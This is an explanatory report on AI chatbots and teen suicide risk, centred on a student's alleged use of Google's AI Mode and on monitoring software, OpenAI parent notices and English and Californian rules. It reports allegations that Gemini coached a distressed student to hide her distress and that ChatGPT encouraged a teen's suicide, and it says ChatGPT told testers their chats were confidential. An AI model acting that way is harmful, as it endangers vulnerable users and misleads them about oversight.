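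AFP reported that the features Emma used were not among the tools Google would disable by default. This appears to conflict with Google's announcement, probably because Google did not list AI Mode separately. AI Mode would be turned off along with Search and could come back when a school turned Search on.

Google says the policy gives schools more choice. It at least forces schools to make a decision about AI, even those that never wanted to, and an administrator who turns on Search in 2027 will know that AI comes with it. Emma's parents say they did not know she had access to Gemini. The policy would have helped them only if the school had kept Search off or told families what it was turning on.

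A Google executive told the *Times* that the company would not offer Search without AI because "search and AI are deeply integrated." That is true of ranking, which has used machine learning for years, but critics are asking Google to remove only a chatbot and some written summaries. Google already plans to let schools choose which AI feature students see, and Common Sense Media found that AI Mode sometimes returned ordinary links with no AI answer. Since Google can evidently show students a page of links, its refusal looks more like a product decision than a technical limit.

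Critics mainly object that schools are too dependent on Google to say no. Love reported that Google's Chrome operating system ran on 58 percent of the tablets shipped to K-12 schools last year, compared with 22 percent for Microsoft's. In Love's report, Josh Golin, the head of Fairplay, which opposes advertising aimed at children, accused Google of trying to "strong-arm schools." Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, also criticized Google. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’*, described concern among educators and parents. A photograph with the Associated Press story in Education Week shows students, teachers and parents protesting across the street from a Google office in Chicago on November 11.

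School administrators can set a different search engine on students' Chromebooks, and some search engines let users turn AI answers off. Switching takes work, and the school would have to check the new engine's filtering, but students would still have access to the web without Google Search. Liddell told AFP that schools should turn Search off until Google removes AI Mode or makes sure that every student is always safe using it.

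The parents who sued Google in Texas on December 1 are asking a court to force the change instead. The EdTech Law Center, which represents Emma's family, is also one of the firms behind that lawsuit, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). If the plaintiffs win, schools could keep Google Search without AI Mode, an option Emma's school did not have.

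## Monitoring software that reads chatbot conversations

Emma's lawyers say she used AI Mode heavily for months, and nobody has reported an alert about any of those conversations. By November 2025, the month before her heavy use began, GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed Systems were all selling schools software that reads students' conversations with chatbots. Whether such software would have caught her messages depends partly on what her school had bought, which isn't public, and partly on whether the product covered AI Mode, which is hard to find out.

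### What GoGuardian's products cover

Nobody has said publicly whose software Emma's school used. GoGuardian's products are the easiest to check because the company publishes detailed manuals. Its suicide-prevention product, Beacon, already scanned searches, web pages and email. In July 2025, the company announced that Beacon could also detect signs of self-harm in conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI (GoGuardian, 2025).

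GoGuardian trains Beacon on examples labeled by people with experience of mental-health risks. When a student's activity resembles those examples, Beacon sends an alert that includes half an hour of browsing history. It sorts alerts into five phases. Schools must receive notifications for the Active Planning phase, but they can turn off the other four. A school that did so might not get an alert until a student began making plans, even if she had already written about feeling hopeless.

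Neither the July announcement nor the press release GoGuardian (2025) issued that September mentions AI Mode. A school could have taken "Gemini" to mean only the Gemini app or everything Google builds on its Gemini models. A year later, GoGuardian (2026) said Beacon covered "dozens of AI platforms" but did not list them. Beacon might still have picked up a question a student typed into Google's search box, even if it could not follow the conversation afterwards.

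GoGuardian now has a second feature, prompt visibility, that can read AI Mode. It is part of GoGuardian Admin, the company's web filter. According to GoGuardian's *Review AI Activity with Prompt Visibility*, the trial version ran from July 9 to July 24, 2026, almost four months after the alert about Emma.

| | Beacon's chatbot alerts | Prompt visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Summer 2025 | July 2026 |
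| Reads | "Chat content"; the announcements don't specify whether this includes replies | Students' prompts and the chatbot's replies |
| Covers AI Mode | Not named | Yes, if the school changes a Google setting |
| Looks for | Signs of self-harm or harm to others | Cheating, sexual content and attempts to get around filters |
| Result | An alert to the people on the escalation list | A transcript that an administrator can review |

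In the November 2026 version of its manual, GoGuardian tells administrators that they must use a Google setting to stop students from sharing pages and files with AI Mode before the software can capture AI Mode conversations. The setting is easy to miss because its name doesn't suggest that it affects monitoring. If administrators leave it unchanged, they will see no AI Mode conversations in the reports and may conclude that students aren't having any. The capture feature also works only in a browser and does not block anything.

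An AI model labels most captured conversations "Appropriate," "Concerning" or "Needs Context." As of September 2026, GoGuardian did not include self-harm among the subjects that make a conversation "Concerning," so the label would not help an administrator find a conversation about suicide. The administrator could still find it by reading the transcripts, and Beacon might send its own alert.

The labels also depend only on what the student wrote, while much of Emma's lawsuit is about what Gemini allegedly wrote back, including advice on hiding her distress. If a student asked an innocent question and got a dangerous answer, the system would label the conversation based on the question. The transcripts would at least give schools the kind of chat records that Emma's lawyers accuse Google of withholding.

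Emma often wrote late at night, so the school's settings for those hours would have mattered too. GoGuardian's July 2025 update let schools pause Beacon outside school hours and collected after-hours alerts into a single email each morning. An email the next morning could have come too late on the evening when Emma's mother watched her write a suicide note. GoGuardian's June 2026 manual describes faster options that a school has to set up, including immediate text messages and a backup contact who gets the alert if the first person doesn't respond.

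### What the companies report, and what nobody has tested

Securly analyzed nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI in more than 1,300 districts from December 1, 2025, to February 20, 2026, almost exactly the months of Emma's heavy use, Education Week (2026) reported. It flagged about 1 in 50 for violence, cyberbullying or self-harm, or roughly 24,000 interactions, an average of about 18 per district in under three months. Staff in an average district could probably follow up on that many, though large districts must have had far more. In a later update, Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days*, the share was still about 2 percent, and Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular chatbot.

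These figures count what the software flagged, so they include false alarms and leave out missed cases. A student whose chatbot the software couldn't read would not appear in them.

Schools still need monitoring even if they block the best-known chatbots. Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools* reports high-risk alerts from activity on more than 130 AI-related sites, even in districts that block most generative AI. Emma's school had also blocked the best-known chatbots, but she allegedly still reached AI Mode.

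No independent test of how well any of these products reads chatbot conversations appears to be public. O'Daffer and colleagues reviewed 14 monitoring companies' websites and found that most gave little or no information about error rates, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*. The digital-rights group EFF says its project showed that monitoring software flags websites for spurious reasons, but flagging a website is a different task from following a long conversation. Researchers could test the newer features by typing scripted conversations into test student accounts and counting the alerts, much as Common Sense Media counted referrals in AI Mode.

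The companies' own success figures are weak evidence that the software prevents harm. GoGuardian advertises that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm." According to a footnote in its September 2025 press release, this is the number of at-risk students Beacon alerted schools to between March 2020 and July 2024. Some of those students may not have been in danger, and others may have been harmed anyway.

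Schools are buying monitoring software despite the lack of testing. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) reported that schools across the country were increasingly turning to software that scans students' conversations with chatbots. Gizmodo's summary of Bloomberg's findings, *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now*, says monitoring companies now cover most American K-12 students. Julie O'Brien of GoGuardian told Bloomberg that AI chats came up in "about every meeting" she had with customers.

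Lightspeed gave Bloomberg a breakdown of the problematic conversations it had found. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, accounted for 45.9 percent and ChatGPT for 37 percent. All other services made up 17.2 percent, which would include AI Mode if Lightspeed covered it. The breakdown doesn't show which chatbot is most dangerous, because a service can rank first just because it is popular or easier for the software to read.

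People other than counselors may want to see a school's records of what students write. Bloomberg cited a study in which 6 percent of educators said immigration authorities had contacted them because of student activity that monitoring software had picked up.

### When police respond first

In DeLand, Florida, a 13-year-old boy allegedly typed "How to kill my friend in the middle of class" into ChatGPT on a school device. Gaggle, his school's monitoring software, flagged the question. The sheriff's office dated the incident to September 26, according to Suggest. The case drew national coverage in October 2025.

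The alert went straight to a school police officer, according to Futurism's *13-Year-Old Arrested for Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend*, which relied on a report by the local station WFLA. Futurism described the alert as immediate, while Vice's *13-Year-Old Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How To Kill His Friend* (2025) said the officer arrived "within hours." Both may be right if the alert arrived within moments and the arrest took longer, because Suggest describes a deputy stationed at the school who reported the question before other deputies came.

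The boy told deputies he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. They arrested him and booked him into juvenile custody, and the authorities did not disclose the charges, according to Particle.news' *Florida 13-Year-Old Arrested After ChatGPT Query About Killing Classmate*. The sheriff's office called the incident "another 'joke' that created an emergency on campus" and asked parents to talk to their children, in a statement quoted in Muffett's *Florida student asks ChatGPT how to kill his friend*.

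The software seems to have been right to flag that sentence, because someone had to find out quickly whether the boy meant it. An officer already in the building may have been able to ask him soonest. But the officer could have asked without arresting him, and a teacher or counselor who knew both boys might have judged his answer better.

The earlier Tennessee case, described in the Associated Press report *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), shows more clearly what can go wrong. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl was chatting with classmates through a service tied to her school email. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning.

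Her mother says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a jail cell. In a lawsuit against the school system, the girl's parents allege that they had to wait until the following day to talk to her. The court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

Her mother called the comments "wrong" and "stupid" but said the context showed they weren't a threat. The teasing earlier in the same conversation gave good reason to doubt that her daughter was planning an attack. Lurye does not report who read it before the arrest. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to law enforcement immediately, which gave school staff a strong reason to call the police before reading the rest of the conversation.

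Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the AP that the school system had not used the product as intended. He said it was meant to find early warning signs before problems reached the police, and that he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment." He has a point, since Gaggle did not arrest anyone, but a company that sells alerts in a state with a law like Tennessee's can foresee that some of them will reach the police.

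Police elsewhere have their own reasons to act firmly. The sheriff of Volusia County, which includes DeLand, said his agency had spent nearly $21,000 in a few days investigating bogus school threats, according to WOGX's *Florida boy, 11, arrested for alleged school shooting threat*. A visible arrest may deter some false threats, but it also increases the harm done by a mistake, and a flag identifies an account, not always the person using it. After an automated alert in the same county in 2026, investigators traced threatening messages to a boy's account, then concluded that his former girlfriend had logged in as him, according to WFLA News' *12-Year-Old Arrested Over Florida School Shooting Threat* (2026).

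Police also respond to alerts about suicide. Lurye reported that the school safety program in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and that 72 led to involuntary hospitalization under a state law for people who pose a danger to themselves or others. Some of those students may have urgently needed a hospital, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the AP that a very high number of children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging.

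EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* describes a different response to an alert in another Florida county, Putnam. At around 7 p.m., middle-school counselor Brittani Phillips got a "severe" alert about an eighth grader from an AI therapy platform that her students use outside school hours, and she spent the evening on the phone with the student's mother. Emma's alert was handled more like this one. Although she also had an emergency psychiatric evaluation, her parents took her to it.

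Schools can often decide in advance who receives each type of alert. GoGuardian's manual, for example, describes separate escalation lists for different types. A district could send suicide alerts to counselors and involve the police only if nobody can reach the family. For threats against others, it could alert a counselor at the same time as the officer, so that someone who knows the student has a say before an arrest.

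### Gaggle's own chatbot

In April 2026, Gaggle launched ReachOut AI, a chatbot for students aged 8 to 18. Students choose a character and talk to it about their feelings. According to Gaggle, trained crisis counselors oversee all chats "in real time" and can step in, while software looks for worrying words and patterns.

Gaggle's service goes well beyond what Google has described for AI Mode, whose safeguards operate only within the chat. It resembles the arrangement in Putnam County, where the company running the chatbot can contact someone at the school. If Gaggle's counselors do follow every chat, a student in Emma's position would have had an adult reading her messages from the start.

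Critics of the wider market see a conflict of interest. Bloomberg pointed out that the companies warning educators about deadly chatbots were also selling the software to monitor them. One of the warnings it quoted, "Student lives depend on it," comes from GoGuardian's July 2025 announcement. Gizmodo noted that Lightspeed's website carried headlines about two young people who died by suicide and whose families blame chatbots. The objection applies even more strongly to Gaggle, which now warns schools about chatbots while selling them both software to monitor students and a chatbot of its own. GoGuardian has a different conflict. Schools rely on it to report trouble in Gemini conversations, but it also helps promote Gemini by advertising Beacon jointly with Google and directing schools to Gemini for Education.

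Gaggle argues that students are already confiding in AI, and that without an alternative from their school they will do it on platforms with "no safety net." Jacob Huss, who directs ReachOut AI, said in the launch announcement from Gaggle (2026) that it offers "a trained human being ready to step in when it matters most." Gaggle can profit from this danger and still be right about it, but its product should be tested independently, as smoke alarms are.

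Company estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots for emotional help differ. Gaggle says 69 percent of teenagers have asked general-purpose AI tools for guidance on personal or emotional questions, while Lightspeed says 42 percent of students use chatbots for emotional support. The figures may come from different questions, but a school deciding whether to buy a chatbot would want to know which is closer to its own students' habits.

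Gaggle's promises to students and staff are also hard to reconcile. In its launch announcement, Gaggle offers students an "anonymous" space, but on its product page, it tells staff that the chatbot "identifies students in need who are not on your radar." A student who believes she is anonymous might write things she would never knowingly tell her school. In a sample conversation that the company labels as invented, a student who feels invisible says she doesn't want a hotline, and the chatbot replies, "I see you, Heather." A lonely child might find that comforting, but it could also encourage her to keep confiding in software instead of people.

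Some school chatbots limit how long students can talk. Education Week (2026) reported that one of them, Alongside, disables its chat if a student sends more than 60 messages in under three hours. It also alerts counselors and administrators about high-risk topics. An outside assessment rated Alongside as low risk but found that it had trouble flagging signs of eating disorders.

Gaggle advertises ReachOut AI as available around the clock, but its free-trial page lists operating hours of 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern time. Paying schools may get longer hours, which would matter for a student who, like Emma, does much of her writing late at night.

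## Alerts sent by the AI product itself: OpenAI's parent notices and England's school standard

Gaggle's chatbot and the therapy platform in Putnam County can alert a counselor because a school signed up for the service. ChatGPT, which many more teenagers use, had no feature for warning a parent until September 2025, a month after a family sued OpenAI over their son's death.

### What the Raine family alleges OpenAI detected

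Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Like Emma, he had first used a chatbot for schoolwork.

OpenAI runs moderation software that scores how likely a message is to contain self-harm content. The Raines' complaint alleges that this software flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with scores above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. His parents say OpenAI never ended a conversation because of the flags and never contacted them.

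A high score shows what a message is about, not how much danger its writer is in, so a student's essay on suicide prevention might also score highly. But if the family's numbers are right, OpenAI could have ignored every score below 90 percent and still had 23 occasions to ask a person to review the account. The reviewer would also have seen the flags becoming more frequent.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That is compatible with the family's account, since showing a crisis line in a chat does not alert anyone outside it. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out that a human therapist would have had reporting duties that did not apply to ChatGPT.

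### How a notice reaches a parent

Before OpenAI can send a parent notices, the parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 have to link their ChatGPT accounts. Either can invite the other, and a teenager who is invited has to accept. A parent can link to several children, but each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Once the accounts are linked, OpenAI checks the adult's identity, and it can take a few hours before the account is ready to send notices.

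OpenAI's software then looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. When it finds some, a small, specially trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) adds that the company was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if someone's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

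OpenAI's short notice names the type of concern and may suggest where to get help, but it doesn't quote the teenager, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript. Emma's mother could watch her daughter typing, but a parent with only the notice would have to ask their child what they wrote.

OpenAI has widened the system since its launch. In July 2026, it began notifying parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. In August, it launched a teen version of ChatGPT, which it turns on automatically for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It also added notices about disordered eating that month. OpenAI has committed to sending notices within an hour once accounts are linked, a company representative said in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety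 Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

### How well the notices work

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many notices it has sent, how quickly they arrived or how many were false alarms. It released its first report on teenagers' use on October 7, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), citing Reuters, teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The article includes no figures on notices.

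The main outside evidence came out the same day, in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including companies whose products it tests. Its researchers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for up to an hour. None of these new accounts triggered a notice to the parent. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did.

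Tech Times UK reported that the testers received two notices across 450 prompts, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource. One early notice can be enough to alert a parent, so it makes more sense to measure detection by account than by prompt. Measured by prompt, the rate would be less than 1 percent (2 of 251).

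By that measure the result is still poor. If the system had a 50 percent chance of catching each conversation, the odds of it missing all of them on 12 separate accounts would be about 1 in 4,000, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI says much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Since OpenAI says only that linking can take "several hours," both statements may be true. Repeating the test on accounts that had been linked for a week could settle the matter.

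The institute suspects that notices depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Such a design could make sense because reviewers can judge a pattern more reliably than a single sentence, and they might reasonably take scripted messages from a day-old account for a test. It would suit a case like Emma's, which allegedly developed over more than three months, but would fail a teenager who first mentioned suicide to ChatGPT on the night she wrote about a plan.

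The first version of the controls also had timing problems. Zhu tested them with a simulated teen account for the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, and listed delayed enforcement among her concerns in *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*.

### Who gets no notice

If a parent and teenager have not linked their accounts, the teenager still gets the teen version of ChatGPT but the parent gets no notices, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent when that happens, which is a useful warning, but the safety notices stop.

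A 13-year-old who registers as an adult may never be switched to the teen version. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers told ChatGPT repeatedly, over many days, that they were 13, but it never moved their adult accounts into teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that it relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age.

The system may not cover school accounts. In its instructions, OpenAI tells families who have trouble linking accounts to sign in to the teenager's "personal ChatGPT account" and does not mention school-managed accounts. A school also could not realistically ask every family to link accounts with every AI company whose products its students might come across.

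Even if Google had offered notices like OpenAI's, Emma's parents would have had to sign up for warnings about a product they say they didn't know she could use. But her school already managed her Google account and presumably had her parents' phone numbers. A system for school accounts could alert the school by default, so families wouldn't have to set anything up.

### England's standards for AI in schools

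England's Department for Education has taken that approach in *Generative AI* (2025), a set of safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges, which it published in January 2025 and revised in January 2026. The first version asked for "robust activity logging procedures," according to *Generative AI product safety expectations*. The revision added sections on mental health, emotional dependence and manipulation. Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* quotes Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, as saying that high-profile cases had drawn attention to a possible link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

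The department now expects student-facing products to detect signs of distress. These include mentions of suicide or self-harm, references to depression or psychosis, and phrases like "no one will help." They also include patterns of use, such as a spike in use at night, a sudden increase in requests for help, and repeated refusals to end a session.

Products should respond in proportion to what they detect. They might first show a student a support page, and in more serious cases they should notify the school's designated safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection. They should also record students' prompts and the AI's replies, and report to teachers how long each student uses the product. They should tell teachers how much a student is sharing in emotional conversations without showing them the content.

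Under *Generative AI*, a product should not start working until the school has entered its safeguarding lead's contact details for escalation and the supplier has confirmed them. The school should be able to update those details easily, and it should agree with the supplier on how quickly high-risk alerts must arrive.

These standards are not law. The department addresses them mainly to suppliers and phrases them as things it "expects," with no penalty for a company that ignores them. A minister told Parliament in June 2026 that they set clear expectations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026). In practice, enforcement falls to schools, which can refuse to buy a product that doesn't meet the standards. This works less well when a feature appears inside software a school already depends on. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government was making sure that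 schools and parents knew about, and consented to, AI features built into products such as Google Workspace for Education. The minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026), referred to the same standards.

Some of the laws the department cites are binding. Britain's Online Safety Act covers generative AI services that search live websites, which is a fair description of AI Mode. It requires them to protect children from content that encourages suicide or gives instructions for it. This duty concerns what children see and doesn't require a company to contact a school.

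### Emma's case under the English standards

The standards do not apply in North Carolina. In England they would probably cover AI Mode on a school account, because the department includes any generative AI product that someone has "made accessible" for use in education. Google might still argue that AI Mode is a general search feature. The table assumes that the standards apply and that the family's allegations are true.

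| What the family alleges | What the English standards expect | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emma used AI Mode late into the night | Detect spikes in night-time use | A weak sign alone, useful alongside others |
| She wrote that she was "probably severely depressed but no one knows" | Detect references to mental illness and phrases that suggest isolation | Good grounds for telling the safeguarding lead |
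| She asked how to stop her addiction to asking AI questions | End sessions at a time limit and report signs of emotional dependence | Shorter sessions, and probably an alert |
| She asked about ways to end her life | Block harmful answers and alert staff | An alert, possibly weeks before March 17 |
| Gemini coached her on hiding her distress | Always direct a distressed student to human help | A clear breach of the standards |
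| Google withheld readable chat records from schools and parents | Record prompts and replies | Staff could have checked what she had written |
| The monitoring software's alert went to a counselor who had left | Confirm the contact before the product starts working | Possibly none |

Her message about depression appears, undated, in the press release by the EdTech Law Center and its co-counsel. She wrote in it that she had felt happy three months earlier. If her troubles began in December, as the lawyers say, she probably wrote the message in late February or March. A product that followed the standards might have alerted the school earlier, based on her questions about suicide or her night-time use, but the public accounts don't show when those questions began.

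The last row shows a weakness in the standards. The department says that products should keep contact details current, but it does not ask suppliers to recheck them after setup. A supplier could confirm a counselor's details at setup, and they would still go out of date when the counselor left. A supplier could fix this by asking the contact each term to confirm that they still work at the school.

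An alert under the standards would also go to the school, so staff would still have had to call Emma's parents. The standards apply to AI products, so they would cover the conversations in which Gemini allegedly advised Emma on a eulogy, but not necessarily the "Funeral" document, which she wrote in Google Docs.

### California's companion chatbot law

Emma's family is suing under a California law that, unlike the English standards, people can enforce in court. It took effect on January 1, 2026, so it doesn't apply to her first month of heavy use. Under the version passed in 2025, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

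Under the law, a company may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

The law doesn't require alerts to parents or schools, so a company could comply with it without alerting anyone, even when it should have done so by England's standards. Google's best evidence may be Common Sense Media's finding that AI Mode almost always gave a referral when testers wrote about suicidal thoughts. The family can answer that the protocol must also prevent harmful content, not just provide referrals.

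First, though, the family has to show that AI Mode is a companion chatbot. The law defines one as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The word "capable" helps the family because it makes what AI Mode can do matter more than why Google built it.

Google has two obvious replies. First, the law excludes bots used only for certain practical purposes, such as customer service, technical assistance and "productivity and analysis related to source information." A search tool resembles the last of these, but the word "only" makes the exclusion hard to apply to a product that also answers questions about a user's feelings. Second, Google can dispute that AI Mode sustained a relationship. School users under 18 did not have AI Mode's usual activity history, so it may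 have started each conversation with no memory of the one before. If so, the missing records the family complains about could help Google's defense. Emma might still have experienced the conversations as one relationship, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough to count as a sustained one.

Emma also lives in North Carolina, and courts generally presume that California's laws govern conduct in California. The family can argue that Google designed and ran the product from its headquarters there.

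### Objections to telling an adult

The most obvious objection is privacy. Teenagers ask chatbots about sex, religion and their parents, and a system that checks for danger has to process all of it. OpenAI limits what parents learn by leaving the conversation out of the notice. England's standard requires more record-keeping because suppliers must log every prompt and reply, though the department tells them to store the minimum and restrict access to authorized staff. Both approaches would reveal less to a parent or teacher than the usual alert from monitoring software, which includes the flagged text. But with less information, adults may find it harder to tell whether an alert is an emergency.

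Some teenagers will stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. They may move to one with weaker safeguards, in which case the system has made them less safe, or they may talk to a friend instead, which could be better. Little public evidence shows which is more common, but OpenAI could learn a lot by checking whether teenagers write less about suicide after their accounts are linked.

It would help to tell teenagers honestly about the limits of confidentiality. Therapists tell young patients at the start that they will break confidentiality if someone's life is in danger, and many young people confide in them anyway. ChatGPT seems to have handled this badly. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the chatbot told testers it would not tell anybody about their conversations, according to Tech Times UK. A teenager who was told this would have good reason to feel betrayed if her mother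 then received a notice.

Telling a parent can also make things worse if the parent is violent or is the reason for the child's distress. A notice that leads to questions may put a gay teenager whose parents don't know in more danger. OpenAI's system offers some protection because a teenager has to accept the link and can end it, but a controlling parent can insist that the teenager accept and keep it. OpenAI says it checks identities because of the risk of connecting a teenager to "a bad actor", but these checks can only confirm who an adult is, not whether the home is safe. England's choice of recipient is better in this respect, because a safeguarding lead has training in child protection and can decide whether to call the parents, another relative or social services. However, school staff may not be available at night.

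OpenAI said at the launch that it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, and that this was better than staying silent. That is reasonable if false alarms are fairly rare, but even an accurate detector produces many when few of the people it checks are in danger. Human review should remove some, if the reviewers can keep up. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, ABC7 News reported. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Only those with linked teen accounts could trigger a parent notice, and OpenAI has not said how many there are.

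Missed cases may do more harm than false alarms if parents rely on the notices and pay less attention themselves. Tom Siegel, who heads the Youth AI Safety Institute, told Fried that parents "can't outsource taking care of our kids" to an early and buggy product. OpenAI also warns in its instructions that the notices are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern.

From July 2027, California's law will require companies to report each year how many times their companion chatbots referred users to crisis services. The reports will not have to include how often a company alerted another person, or whether that person reached the child in time.

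## Vancouver, Washington: what alerts contain and who sees them

Alerts from school monitoring software usually include what the student wrote, which can be very personal, while OpenAI's warnings to parents leave out the teenager's words. The school district in Vancouver, Washington, accidentally gave two reporters access to almost 3,500 files of students' writing.

The district used Gaggle, the company whose alerts preceded the arrests of 13-year-olds in Florida and Tennessee. Claire Bryan of The Seattle Times and Sharon Lurye of The Associated Press had filed a public records request to learn what kinds of writing set off its alerts. Gaggle saves a screenshot of the activity behind each alert, according to their article, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). School officials sent the reporters links to the screenshots, not realizing that anyone with a link could open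 the files without a password. The students' names were still on the files. The article came out in March 2025 as part of a joint investigation by eight newsrooms, including The Hechinger Report.

### What students had written

The investigation takes its title from a question one student typed into a search engine. Another student threatened suicide in an email to someone who did not return their love. A gay teenager kept an online diary about living with homophobic parents. Other files contained poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots, and in some, students described their own suicide attempts, according to Newsday. Bryan said in KNKX's *WA school districts monitoring thousands of students 24/7* (2025) that students had also emailed teachers about abuse at home. An alert passes such an email to people other than the teacher the student chose to tell.

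Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents in Vancouver for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. If both counts come from the released files, these two categories make up about half of those files. Many of the alerts were serious, but others were false alarms, including one about a student's essay on the importance of consent.

Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly a tenth of the district's enrollment. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the share was about one in four, perhaps because students there write more fiction and more about themselves. Bryn Foster, a sophomore at the school, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. According to Gaggle's customer profile *Vancouver Public Schools*, the district already used the software for grades 3 to 12 and extended it to all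 grades during remote learning.

Gaggle's own descriptions of what its software reads are confusing. In a letter to three senators, Gaggle (2021) said it did not monitor web browsing. Its current privacy page, *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, says in one place that Gaggle does not monitor web browsers and in another that it monitors activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome. The search about the boyfriend suggests that the second statement is accurate, at least for Vancouver. A student who had read only the statement that Gaggle does not monitor browsers could reasonably have thought the search was private.

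### Who reads an alert

Gaggle says two of its employees read a student's flagged writing before anyone at the school does. The first reads the flagged passage and surrounding text and discards false alarms. The second decides how urgent the rest are. If an item is worrying but can wait, Gaggle emails the district's emergency contacts, who may be counselors, principals or other officials. If someone seems to be in immediate danger, Gaggle phones those contacts.

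Gaggle asks the police to check on a child when three attempts to reach a contact fail and the child's life appears to be at risk. It says this happens in about 0.41 percent of the cases it reports to schools. As described, this process is more careful than what much of the industry offers, since O'Daffer and colleagues found that fewer than half of monitoring companies advertise any human review.

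Gaggle also says that it anonymizes all student information. This is true of what most of its reviewers see, but the alert has to name the student so that a counselor can identify and help them. The text is therefore no longer anonymous when it reaches people who know the student.

Gaggle deletes ordinary material after 30 days, but it keeps anything it has treated as an incident until the student graduates or leaves, the district ends its contract, or the district asks for deletion. It could therefore keep a screenshot of a third grader's writing for almost ten years.

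### Speed against confidentiality

Anyone who has a link that needs no password can open it. That could be a colleague who receives a forwarded email, a relative who picks up an unlocked phone or, as in Vancouver, a reporter who files a records request.

Gaggle told the reporters that it left the links open so that emergency contacts, who often get alerts on their phones late at night, could respond quickly. After learning what had happened in Vancouver, Gaggle changed the system so that a screenshot opens without a login for only 72 hours, after which a reader has to sign in to a Gaggle account. The company said it had already been working on this feature but had not yet given it to every customer.

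Some alerts do require a fast response. In the 2021 letter, a Denver school official describes calls from Gaggle at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The letter also includes an account from Chris Taylor, a high-school principal who received an alert about a student on a Friday evening when the district's student records system was down. He, the assistant principal and the police chief rushed to the school to find a paper copy of the parents' contact details, and the girl's mother reached her just before she could attempt suicide. Gaggle chose these stories to persuade senators, so they are not a fair sample of its alerts. Still, if Taylor's account is right, the mother might have arrived too late if a forgotten password had delayed the response by a few minutes.

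But Taylor lost time finding a phone number, and an open link would not have helped with that. Including the parents' number in the alert would have helped, but it would also have put more of the family's private information in a message that might reach the wrong person.

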